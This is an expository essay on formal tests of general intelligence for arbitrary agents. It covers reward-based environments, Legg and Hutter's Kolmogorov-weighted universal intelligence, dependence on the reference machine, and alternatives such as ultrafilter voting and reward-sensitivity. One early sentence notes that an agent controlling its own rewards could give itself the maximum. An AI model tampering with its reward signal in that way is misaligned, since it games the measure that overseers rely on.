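# Which properties make an environment a good measure of general intelligence

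## Agents, environments and scores

An intelligence test for arbitrary agents scores any person, animal or computer program on one scale. Computer scientists have worked on such tests since the late 1990s because the established tests each fit a single kind of subject. An IQ score places a person within a human population, and machines have no comparable population. Comparative psychologists write separate tests for separate species, but the designer's own senses can still bias the design. For example, Legg and Hutter (2007) note in *Universal Intelligence* that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by other senses.

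Most proposals for a common scale follow one plan. The tester places the agent in a number of environments, records how well it does in each, and combines the results. An environment in this sense is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a number series, a maze, a board game or a box with buttons. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the average form of the combined score as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every μ in M.

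The symbol π stands for the agent and M for the set of environments from which the test draws. R(π, μ) is the agent's result in environment μ, E is the average over any randomness in that result, and p(μ) is the environment's weight in the total. The formula gives a number for almost any choice of M, including choices that make the number worthless. If results run from 0 to 1 in one environment and from 0 to 10,000 in another, the environment with the larger range almost entirely determines the total. Other defects are harder to spot, which is why it matters what properties the environments in M must have for the total to measure anything like general intelligence.

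### Actions, observations and rewards

The agent and environment interact in rounds, or interaction steps. In each step, the agent performs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that rates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

A tester can explain a task to an adult human, but explanation achieves little with a dog and may achieve nothing with an unfamiliar program. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards instead of instructions, as animal trainers do, and let the agent work out the task from them. They acknowledge the drawback that a tester cannot tell from a low score alone whether the agent failed at the task or never discovered what it was.

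A reward that comes from outside the agent is also somewhat artificial, because pain arises inside a person and the physical universe does not define rewards for anyone. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate model would put a separate goal system between the agent and the world. They make that system part of the environment for simplicity, and they keep it out of the agent's control because an agent that set its own rewards could give itself the maximum.

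Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, write the history of an interaction as a string r₁o₁a₁r₂o₂a₂…, where r, o and a are the reward, the observation and the action at each step. An environment is then a conditional probability,

μ(rₖoₖ | r₁o₁a₁ … rₖ₋₁oₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁),

which is the probability that reward rₖ and observation oₖ come next, given everything that has happened so far. An agent has the same form, π(aₖ | r₁o₁a₁ … rₖoₖ), the probability that it takes action aₖ given the history up to that point. Where a single outcome has probability 1 at every step, the agent or environment is deterministic.

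These definitions do not specify what is inside the agent, which could be an algorithm or a human pressing buttons on a keyboard. A vast table of stored answers would therefore score as well as a system that worked out the same answers. The philosopher Ned Block had raised this objection against the Turing test. Legg and Hutter accept the consequence because they are interested in how well a system performs across many environments, not in how it does so.

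Another complaint is that the loop places the agent outside the world it acts on, whereas a real program runs on hardware that the world can slow down, alter or switch off. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes a measure for agents that their environment computes, can modify, and constrains in time and space. Most work on testing still treats the agent as separate from its environment, which seems a tolerable simplification for a laboratory test that lasts minutes.

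### A chimpanzee with three buttons

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give a small example. A chimpanzee has three buttons, B1, B2 and B3, and sees three cells, C1, C2 and C3. At each step, a ball appears in one of the cells with equal probability. If the chimpanzee presses the button that corresponds to the cell with the ball, the experimenter gives it a banana (reward 1). If it presses any other button, it gets nothing (reward 0). The chimpanzee gets one free banana at the start.

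The ball is in C1 a third of the time, so an agent that always presses B1 gets a third of a banana per press on average, or 10 bananas from 30 presses. In this environment, that is no better than pressing at random, which also averages 10. An agent that follows the ball gets one banana per press, or 30. The free banana adds one to each total.

A real chimpanzee has to learn the rule. Suppose it presses at random for 30 steps, learns the rule, and follows the ball from then on. Over 100 presses, its expected total is 10 + 70 = 80 bananas, against about 33 for the agent that stays with B1. If the session ended after 30 presses, the two would have the same expected total. A longer session can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly settles for a reward of 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 per step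 thereafter. Their totals are 90 and 36 after 100 steps, and 900 and 936 after 1,000.

Letting the session run forever does not solve the problem. The standard score in a single environment is the expected cumulative reward, V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …), and with one banana at stake on every press, this sum is infinite for both the ball-follower and the B1-presser. In Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's second version, the rewards shrink instead. A robot presses the buttons, starting with nothing, and earns 1/2 for a correct first press, 1/4 for a correct second press, and so on, which caps the total at 1. The B1-presser's expected score is then 1/3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1/3, and the ball-follower scores 1.

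The scores are finite, but half of the total reward depends on the first press and three quarters on the first two, before any agent could have discovered the rule. The chimpanzee that needed 30 presses to learn would score within a billionth of 1/3, almost the same as the agent that never learned anything. The way an environment distributes its rewards can therefore hide the difference a tester hopes to find.

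Raw scores are also hard to compare across environments. In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, the player guesses how many heads two coin tosses will produce and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. The same success rate would be mediocre in the button game.

### Kinds of environment

In the button game, the next reward depends only on the last observation and action, and the next position of the ball doesn't depend on anything that came before. An environment is a Markov decision process if the last observation and action fix the probabilities of everything that comes next. If the last n observations and actions matter, it is an nth-order Markov decision process. Treating each block of n steps as one large observation turns it into an ordinary Markov decision process.

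An environment is fully observable if the agent's current observation determines the environment's current state, meaning everything about its present condition that affects what happens next. In a partially observable environment, different states can look the same. Suppose the ball moves one cell to the right at every step (and from C3 back to C1), and the experimenter lowers a screen in front of the cells at every second step. On those steps the chimpanzee sees the same blank screen wherever the ball is, so it has to remember the ball's previous position to press the right button. The last two observations are enough to determine the state, so this is a second-order process. If the screen could stay down for any length of time, no fixed number of past steps would be enough.

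The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018) defines it by sets of states, actions and observations, a rule for how one state follows another, a rule for which observation each state produces, and a probability distribution over starting states. The paper treats the reward as part of the observation, so it has no separate reward function.

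Aslanides, Leike and Hutter note in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that state-of-the-art methods typically assume an ergodic Markov decision process, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reject this assumption for a general test. They argue that many real problems are not fully observable, especially social ones, where each individual has a different and partial view of the same situation.

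Environments can also be passive or active. In a passive environment, the agent's actions may affect its rewards but never its observations. The standard example is continuing a letter series. The C-test, an early test built on computational principles, contains items such as a, d, g, j, …, where the answer is m, and no answer changes the letters the test-taker sees. The chimpanzee's game is also passive, because the button the animal presses does not affect where the ball appears. In an active environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, the agent's actions change what it observes next.

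Legg and Hutter regard passive tests as too narrow. They write in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that an agent must be "more than an insightful spectator" to succeed in the real world, because its actions may affect the future and it must choose them with that in mind. Hernández-Orallo, who devised the C-test, largely agrees. He and Dowe hold that an active environment requires planning as well as prediction, along with fully developed perception, attention and memory.

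Some environments that count as passive still require planning. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down at the next step for a larger one. Climbing and sliding brings more than five times as much reward as resting twice, so a good agent has to look ahead. The environment returns no information except the reward, so it is passive by the letter of the definition. Planning is unnecessary only in pure sequence prediction, where each reward depends solely on the agent's guess and the symbol that follows it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe seem to have that narrower class in mind when they say that passive environments would measure prediction and ignore planning.

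### Program length and the universal distribution

A tester who draws on a very large environment class needs a way to compare its members that does not rest on human taste. Both pairs of researchers start from the length of a computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

K_U(x) = the smallest l(p) such that U(p) = x,

where p is a program, l(p) its length, and U the reference machine, the universal computer or programming language that runs it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use the string 1010101010101010 and the language Lisp. A Lisp program could spell out all sixteen digits or could print "10" eight times, and K is the length of whichever Lisp program is shortest. At sixteen digits the repeating program may save little. At a million digits the same pattern needs a program that is hardly any longer, whereas a million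 digits without a pattern need a program about as long as the string.

The choice of reference machine changes these lengths by a limited amount. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translating program, so the values of K for two machines U and V differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This constant hardly matters for a very long string, but for a string of sixteen digits it can be larger than the length being measured, which is a problem for a test made of small environments.

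From K comes the universal distribution, which gives each string the weight 2^(−K(x)), so that every extra bit of program length halves the weight. Suppose that on some machine the shortest program for 1010101010101010 takes 12 bits and the shortest program for an irregular string of the same length takes 20. The regular string then has 2⁸ = 256 times the weight of the irregular one. (The machine must be prefix-free, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. This condition keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1.)

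Environments can have the same weights, because a program can describe an environment, not just a string. A few lines of code can describe the button game. The ball's position is random, but the program only has to compute the probabilities. A version with a thousand arbitrary exceptions to the rule would need a far longer program, so it would get a tiny weight. However, no program can compute K for every string, so anyone using these weights in practice has to approximate them.

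### From a definition to a test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe first list what a scientifically ambitious test should achieve. It should apply to any kind of agent, biological or computational, including systems that nobody has built yet, without favouring one kind. It should work for agents of every ability, from inept to brilliant, and of every speed. It should rest on precise computational concepts and capture the most general notion of intelligence. Its precision should grow with the time available, so that a tester can stop at any moment with an approximate score or continue to get a better one. They admit that a test with all these properties may be impossible, and judge that no test up to 2010 had them all.

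A definition can satisfy much of this list and still be useless to a tester. Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as an agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, each weighted by 2^(−K). They state that this is a definition and not a practical test. Nobody can run an agent in infinitely many environments, or for infinitely many steps in each, or compute the weights.

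Legg and Hutter defend separating the definition of intelligence from tests of it by analogy with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, and in practice they check a sequence against a finite battery of statistical tests. If the battery were the definition, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed every test and so counted as random. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to define the concept as strongly as possible and then look for better tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prefer to start with the test, because a general and formal test also provides a definition, but the reverse is not true.

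Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that it is much harder than it looks to turn the definition into a test by drawing a finite sample of environments, limiting the number of steps, and replacing K with something computable. A version of the banana game illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a test consists of ten environments. In nine of them the experimenter hands over a banana at every step whatever the agent does, and the tenth is the button game. The ball-follower averages 1.00 per step across the ten and the B1-presser 0.93, although the ball-follower has mastered the only real task and the B1-presser has learned nothing. In an infinite sum, the giveaway environments would add the same amount to every agent's total without changing the ranking, but in a sample of ten they take up nine tenths of the testing time and shrink the one informative difference to 0.07 points.

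Short sessions also make scores unreliable. With three presses per environment, the B1-presser has a 1 in 27 chance of a perfect score in the button game, and a slow but capable learner has no time to show what it can learn. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe conclude that a small sample of environments and a limited number of steps give a reliable score only if the environments separate agents of different ability, respond at once, and favour neither good nor bad results for an agent that acts at random. Each condition removes some environments from the class, so the definition loses some of the generality that made it attractive.

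## Which environments to include and how to weight them

Legg and Hutter formalised a verbal definition of intelligence to get universal intelligence, their weighted sum over all computable environments. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they compared psychologists' definitions and found that most describe an individual that deals with surroundings it does not fully know and can succeed or fail there. They condensed these into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent, the goal and the environment are already formalised in the exchange of actions, observations and rewards. It remains to define a wide range and decide how to add up results across it.

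### Every computable environment

Legg and Hutter want to include the widest possible range of environments because they see flexibility as one of the main differences between people and many AI systems. They write that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

The class of all environments, which contains every conditional probability μ that fits the definition, is too large to use. It is uncountably infinite, so some of its members have no finite description and no computer could run them, and most members would have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore include an environment only if a program can compute its probabilities. This still leaves infinitely many environments, with no upper limit on their complexity. It also leaves random environments,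 since a very short program can state that a fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, even though no program can predict the tosses.

The real world might contain processes that no program can simulate, in which case the class of computable environments would leave out some that agents face. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is uncomputable. Quantum computers may be faster than ordinary ones, but an ordinary computer could compute anything they can, given enough time. If physicists discovered an uncomputable process, one could try to rebuild the definition on a stronger model of computation, and an agent that did well in computable environments would most likely still do well in a world with such a process.

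### From Occam's razor to a formula

If the class of environments is infinite, some environments have to count for more than others. Equal weights above zero, however small, add up to infinity, and weights of zero give every agent a score of zero.

Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An agent's observations usually fit many hypotheses about its environment, so it needs some other way to choose among them. Ordinary intelligence tests also reward a preference for simplicity. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, from the rule 2k. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58.

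Good reasoning can end badly in a particular case. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who answers yes gets the note, and a player who answers no loses it. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player has settled on yes, but on that round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure should reward the correct use of Occam's razor on average, which means giving more weight to simple environments.

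To put numbers on this, they list the computable environments as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …, write each environment's position in the list as a binary string, and define K(μ) as the Kolmogorov complexity of that string. Each environment then gets its weight from the universal distribution, 2^(−K(μ)). They also admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps V(π, μ), the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, between 0 and 1. The universal intelligence of π is

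Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in this class.

The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. An environment's weight depends on the length of its description, which is different from how hard it is to do well there.

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to agents whose ranking seems obvious. Deep Blue does extremely well in one environment, chess, but chess has a small weight because the program needed to specify its rules is fairly long, and Deep Blue does badly elsewhere. A much cruder agent keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, and acts at random a tenth of the time. It would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it scores higher overall because it can exploit simple regularities in almost every environment. It still misses some easy patterns, such as when an environment rewards an action only if it differs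 from the previous one. An agent whose table also covers its own past actions can learn this pattern, so it scores higher still.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. At every step, it considers all the computable environments that fit its history, weights them by 2^(−K), and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI is uncomputable because K is uncomputable.

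### The No Free Lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready's No Free Lunch theorem states that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across all finite environments. Some critics have concluded that a universal measure of intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their measure does not use.

That answer is correct, and it makes the choice of weights very important. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves a similar theorem for interactive environments. Its environments are finite state machines, each with a numbered list of states and a table that gives the next state, observation and reward for every combination of state and action. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight, and no machine ever returns to a state it has left. (Hibbard argues that the physical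 universe meets this last condition because of the second law of thermodynamics.) Under these assumptions, every agent has the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards.

For any given state and action, the proof pairs each environment with a twin whose table differs only in the reward for that combination. An agent visits the state at most once, and its history up to that point is the same in both twins, so it is equally likely to collect either reward. Every reward value therefore occurs equally often, whatever the agent does.

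For example, suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, L or R, and then presses again. Each button gives a reward of either 0 or 1 on the first press, and independently 0 or 1 on the second, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible environments. If these have equal weights, an agent that starts with L, repeats it if rewarded and otherwise switches has an expected total reward of 1. So does an agent that always presses L, and so does one that switches whenever a button rewards it. They all do equally well because the result of the first press gives no information about the second.

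Suppose now that the environment where L pays both times and R never does gets a quarter of the weight, its mirror image gets another quarter, and the other fourteen share the remaining half equally. The expected score is then about 1.21 for the agent that repeats what paid, still 1.00 for the agent that always presses L, and 0.79 for the perverse agent. Learning raises the score only because the weights favour environments in which the future resembles the past.

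Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. Unequal weights keep the No Free Lunch theorem from applying to universal intelligence, but they also make an agent's score depend on how well its expectations fit those weights.

### How much weight trivial environments carry

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that Legg and Hutter's weights fall too steeply. They estimate that about 16 environments of complexity 4 or less carry about 95% of the weight, which leaves 5% for all the others, "where more interesting things might happen".

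The estimate cannot be right as stated. A program of at most 4 bits has a weight of at least 1/16, so 16 of them have a total weight of at least 1. The Kraft inequality, which holds for any prefix-free machine, limits the total for all programs to 1, so these 16 would leave no weight for any others. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also suppose that one environment has complexity 1, and so half the weight. There could then be at most seven environments of complexity 4 if there are to be any longer ones. The 95% may come from the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, which is about 94%, but that is the weight of four environments, one of each length from 1 to 4 bits.

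Slightly longer programs can give numbers close to theirs. For example, a machine might have one program of 1 bit, two of 3 bits, four of 5 bits, eight of 7 bits and so on, each describing a different environment.

| Program length | Environments | Weight of each | Weight of the group | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 3 bits | 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 75% |
| 5 bits | 4 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 87.5% |
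| 7 bits | 8 | 1/128 | 1/16 | 93.75% |

The objection still holds after the correction, because fifteen environments carry almost 94% of the weight in this example. An agent that masters these fifteen and earns nothing anywhere else scores about 0.94, while an agent that earns nothing in the 1-bit environment and is perfect in all the others scores 0.5. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe remark that a genius who is not very good at simple things would score badly.

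They add that, on many reference machines, the shortest programs are likely to include environments that always return the same observation and reward. Like the giveaway environments in the banana example, these only shrink the differences between agents' scores. These environments also make sampling inefficient, because a tester who sampled according to the weights would draw the 1-bit environment half the time.

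Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, makes the same complaint with a higher complexity threshold of 100. Almost all environments are more complex than that, he writes, yet an agent's performance in the rest almost completely determines its score. In the example above, all environments beyond 100 bits together get less than 10⁻¹⁵ of the weight. However, about 10¹⁵ environments lie below the threshold, and a 100-bit program can describe something far from trivial, so the low end of the range is more worrying.

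The steep fall in weights does help answer a different objection, that nobody could test an agent in infinitely many environments. Hibbard points out that, on any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. But these environments have the heaviest weights, so this defence is no stronger than the case for caring most about them. Legg and Hutter can also answer this objection with their distinction between a definition and a test.

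Hibbard doubts that case, arguing that Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, whereas in this measure the programs are the questions, and longer programs are harder questions. Weights over an infinite class must eventually shrink towards zero, so he proposes a finite class with a minimum and a maximum program length. The maximum allows complex environments to have more weight than simple ones, and the minimum keeps a few tiny environments from dominating the score.

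Hernández-Orallo and Dowe grant that a minimum length makes the score less dependent on the reference machine, but they see three problems. It is unclear where to set the minimum. Without simple environments, the test has trouble measuring subjects of low intelligence. And an agent usually needs more time in a large environment before its score there becomes reliable. The second problem seems decisive for a test meant to cover everything from insects to advanced programs, though it would matter much less for a test that only compared strong agents. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention a milder remedy, close to a scheme of the computer scientist Chris Wallace, in which all environments up to some level of complexity get equal weight and the weights decline very slowly after that.

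### Changing the reference machine

A program's length depends on the reference machine, and a modest change of machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose environment X takes 3 bits to specify on machine U and 6 bits on machine V, while environment Y takes 5 bits on U and 4 on V. One agent masters only X and another masters only Y. On U the first agent scores 1/8 and the second 1/32, but on V they score 1/64 and 1/16.

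Any two universal machines agree on an environment's Kolmogorov complexity K up to a constant c, so switching machines changes each environment's weight by at most a factor of 2^c. This still allows large changes, since the factor is about a thousand if c is 10 bits and about 10³⁰ if c is 100. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They suggest choosing a simple machine and expect, but do not prove, that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

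Hibbard shows how badly the choice of universal machine can skew the weights. Given any universal machine and any environment, such as chess against a fixed opponent, we can build a new machine on which the one-bit program "1" describes that game. If a program starts with eleven zeros, the new machine skips them and runs the rest as the old machine would. All other programs do nothing. The new machine is still universal, because every environment still has a program, at most 11 bits longer than before. But chess now has half the weight, and all the other environments together have less than a thousandth. An agent's universal intelligence is now about half its result at chess, so Deep Blue scores higher than any general learner that plays chess less well.

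*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a slightly larger class of environments, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and discounts later rewards so that the total stays finite. The class includes an environment that always gives a reward of 1 ("heaven") and one that always gives 0 ("hell"), so no agent can score exactly 0 or exactly 1.

Their simplest construction needs only one environment, in which the agent's first action sends it to heaven or hell forever. If the machine is chosen so that this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either below 0.001 or above 0.999, depending on its first action. The action that leads to hell can be set to the first action taken by AIXI as defined on some ordinary machine. AIXI, the most intelligent agent by the ordinary machine's weights, then scores close to 0, while agents that start with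 any other action score close to 1.

Leike and Hutter prove that a second construction can bring the score of any computable policy, even one that does nothing, as close as one likes to the maximum. The construction gives a large weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. On a machine with these weights, departing from the policy is worthwhile only when following it would bring very little future reward.

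An AIXI that uses these weights to form its own expectations would also follow the policy. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI is right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. Leike and Hutter also prove that such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the test's weights come from an ordinary machine.

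A third construction gives every agent the same score, as in Hibbard's version of the No Free Lunch theorem, although its machine is universal. Only the first m steps count, and the agent has two actions. Every program on this machine begins with m extra bits, and each bit determines whether the environment swaps the two actions at that step. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the effect of every action averages out. This machine has no programs of m bits or fewer. If m is above 100, no environment lies below Alexander's threshold, so his point also requires a fairly ordinary machine.

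Leike and Hutter's remaining result holds on every machine. AIXI itself is uncomputable, but computable agents come arbitrarily close to its score, and others come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. The proof relies on discounting, which makes rewards after some step k hardly matter. An agent can therefore store a table of what AIXI would do in every possible history up to step k and act arbitrarily afterwards. If each reward counts 95% as much as the one before, rewards after step 100 carry about 0.6% of the total weight, and this agent scores within 0.006 of AIXI. The proof shows only that such an agent exists; the table would be absurdly large, and nobody has a general method for filling it in.

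The choice of machine does much less harm in pure prediction. Solomonoff's method of prediction, which uses the same kind of weights, makes a limited number of errors on any deterministic computable sequence, and changing the machine alters that limit only by a constant. A predictor sees the correct symbol at every step, even when it guessed wrong, whereas an agent learns only about the actions it takes. Bad weights can therefore keep an agent from ever trying the action that would correct them, and a wrong first move may be irreversible. Consistent with this, Leike and Hutter note that an AIXI-like agent that looks far enough ahead does approach optimal performance in ergodic Markov decision processes, where every mistake is recoverable.

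One way to rule out the rigged machines is to require a natural one. Markus Müller looked for a preferred set of machines by treating how easily one machine simulates another as a probability of moving between them, then searching for a stable distribution, but none exists. Another option is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. But simulating the standard machine on the one that favours doing nothing takes only about 10 bits if one tolerates a margin of 0.001, and a policy as simple as doing nothing adds little to the program for the reverse simulation. Leike and Hutter note that the requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

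These proofs use machines designed to mislead. They leave open whether two ordinary programming languages would often rank two capable agents differently, and Legg and Hutter may be right that such differences are rare. The proofs do refute the idea that universality alone makes the score objective, so a score can be interpreted only if we know which machine was used to compute it.

### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

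The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, approve of measuring intelligence by performance across many environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. Nature contains both, from elementary particles to galaxies and from single cells to mammals. They accept that simplicity can be well defined and useful in machine learning, where simpler methods can be easier to compute or generalise better to new data, but these practical advantages do not require the truth to be simple.

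Legg and Hutter can partly answer the charge of vagueness, because K is exact for a given reference machine, but the choice of machine is still vague. They can also point out that weights over an infinite list of environments must eventually shrink, whatever anyone believes about the world. However, this does not determine which environments get the most weight or how fast the weights fall.

Legg and Hutter's best reply is probably that the weights need not be estimates of how likely each environment is. An examiner who marks 10 as the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is testing how someone reasons from limited evidence, and makes no claim about how often such series occur in nature. This reply fits the story of the $10 notes well, but it fits less well with their derivation, where they describe the weights as prior probabilities that make complex environments less likely. It also assumes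 that preferring simple hypotheses is intelligent, which is one of the claims Dominitz and Manski dispute.

Nor can a ranking of agents simply drop the weights, because it needs some rule for trading off success in one environment against failure in another. In the decision theory that Dominitz and Manski recommend, the first step is to discard any dominated choice, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and does worse in at least one possible environment. Leike and Hutter prove that this step discards nothing when the class contains every computable environment. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment leads both to the point where their actions first differ, then gives the first agent a reward of 1 forever and the second a reward of 0 forever. Another environment does the reverse, so neither agent dominates the other.

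### Likely environments and voting environments

In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed weighting environments, and the goals an agent might pursue in them, by how likely the agent is to meet them. For a warehouse robot, blocked aisles and mislabelled boxes would then count for a great deal, and a short program that the robot will never encounter would count for almost nothing. This removes the undue influence of tiny environments and gives the weights a plain meaning. The cost is comparability. If the robot and a crow each have weights that suit their own surroundings, their scores are on different scales, and an agent with a narrow and easy life could outscore a versatile one. A tester can use the same weights for both, but must then decide whose world to use, which is as open to dispute as the choice of a reference machine. (The Darwin-Wallace distribution, a later idea in the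 same spirit, derives the weights from evolution.)

Alexander compares the intelligence of two agents without giving either a numerical score. He treats environments as voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. The margin does not matter, so a lead of 10,000 counts no more than a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by noting that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by a constant does not change the task. His agents and environments are all deterministic.

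If environments vote on how to rank agents, the difficulty is how to count infinitely many votes. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. It says that if a voting method always respects a unanimous preference, and ranks any two candidates solely by how voters rank those two, then it follows the preferences of one voter, the dictator. Here the dictator would be a single environment, and no single environment can measure intelligence, because for any agent, there is another that earns the same reward in that environment by performing the same sequence of actions while ignoring everything it observes.

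With infinitely many voters, there are methods without a dictator. Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972 that each corresponds to a free ultrafilter, which one can think of as a list of the sets of environments that are large enough to win. The list has to meet these conditions:

- The empty set is not a winning set.
- Any set that contains a winning set is also a winning set.
- The environments that two winning sets have in common form a winning set.
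- For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others wins.
- No single environment is a winning set. (This is what "free" means.)

Agent A ranks above agent B if the environments in which A earns more reward form a winning set. The conditions imply that any two agents are comparable, and that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. They also imply that no finite set of environments is a winning set, so a tester could delete any finite number of environments, even the billion simplest, without changing any comparison. Legg and Hutter's sum, by contrast, depends almost entirely on a finite number of environments.

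The method can't be used for actual testing, because logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but also that nobody can exhibit one. It also requires an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter. If A earns more in all the even-numbered environments and B in all the odd-numbered ones, some free ultrafilters rank A first and others rank B first. Alexander accepts this and regards the ultrafilter as a parameter that keeps such choices out of the definition.

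More seriously for a measure of general intelligence, the method gives no credit for combining two agents' strengths. Suppose agent A earns the full reward in environments whose first observation is an even number and nothing in the rest, while agent B does the opposite. A third agent acts like A if the first observation is even and like B if it is odd. It earns the full reward everywhere, so Legg and Hutter's sum would rank it above both, but Alexander proves that under his method it always ties with either A or B.

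## Rewards that depend on what the agent does

Some environments don't measure ability, whatever their weight. If an environment gives the same reward at every step, all agents get the same total. If it draws rewards at random, regardless of what the agent does, any difference between two agents' totals is luck. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want a test to use discriminative environments, in which agents of different ability get different scores, and regard the rest as a waste of testing time.

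A complex environment can be just as useless for measuring intelligence. Legg and Hutter imagine one in which actions and observations are related in many complex ways, but the reward is always at its maximum. An agent that does nothing then scores as well as any other. Rewards could also follow the digits of π. An agent that recognised the digits could predict every reward but couldn't change any of them.

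In other environments, no action after the first affects the rewards. One might give a reward of 1 after the first action, whichever it is, and 0 forever afterwards, so all agents get the same score. In the environment that Leike and Hutter use to manipulate the score, the first action leads irreversibly to the highest or the lowest possible reward. Agents get different scores there, but they have to choose before they have any evidence about which action is better, so the difference comes from luck.

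### Reward-sensitive environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require that an agent can influence its rewards at every point. They call a deterministic environment n-actions reward-sensitive if, for every sequence of actions a₁a₂…aₖ, there are two continuations of the same length m, with m no greater than n, such that

total reward of a₁…aₖb₁…bₘ ≠ total reward of a₁…aₖc₁…cₘ.

Whatever the agent has done so far, it must still have two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within n steps. If the environment involves chance, the expected totals must differ.

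For example, suppose an agent stands in front of two doors that lock behind it, and going through either one gives a reward of 0. The left door leads to a room with a lever, where each pull gives a reward of 1 and waiting gives 0. The right door leads to an empty cell where every action gives 0. Before the first action, the agent's choices can change its total reward within two steps, because it can go left and then either pull (total 1) or wait (total 0). Once it is in the left room, they can change the total within one step. The environment is still not reward-sensitive for any n, because no choice changes the total once the agent is in the right cell.

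Adding a second lever behind the right door would fix the environment by making it 2-actions reward-sensitive, even if each pull gave a reward of only 0.1. Choosing the right door would still be a serious mistake that the agent could never undo, but its later actions would affect its score.

The limit n excludes environments that give no reward for thousands of steps before any action matters. With n = 1, every action can make an immediate difference, as in the version of the button game where the rewards halve at each press. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest setting n equal to the number of steps in a session, which seems too high. Suppose a session lasts 30 steps and the lever behind the right door gives a reward only on every thirtieth pull. The environment is 30-actions reward-sensitive, but an agent that goes right has 29 steps left and cannot get any reward. n has to be much smaller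 than the number of steps in a session to prevent such dead ends.

The definition also sets no minimum size for the differences. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention that a tester could set one, such as the gap between the largest and smallest possible rewards.

Even with a minimum, reward-sensitivity does not guarantee that an environment is discriminative. Suppose the experimenter in the button game hides the ball permanently and moves it according to a long list with no pattern. Every press can still win or lose a banana, but an agent that doesn't know the list cannot do better than pressing at random. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe would also like different actions to lead to quite different situations, but they consider this extremely difficult, if not impossible, to formalise.

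### Second chances

Ergodicity, which means the agent can always reach every situation, is usually a stronger condition than reward-sensitivity. The environment with two doors and a lever behind each is reward-sensitive but not ergodic, because the agent can never go back and try the other door. However, ergodicity alone does not make rewards depend on actions, since a maze that the agent can wander through freely is ergodic even if it gives the same reward everywhere. If the maze is finite and deterministic, and at least one place in it offers two actions with different rewards, the agent can always return there and take either, so the maze is also reward-sensitive for a large enough n.

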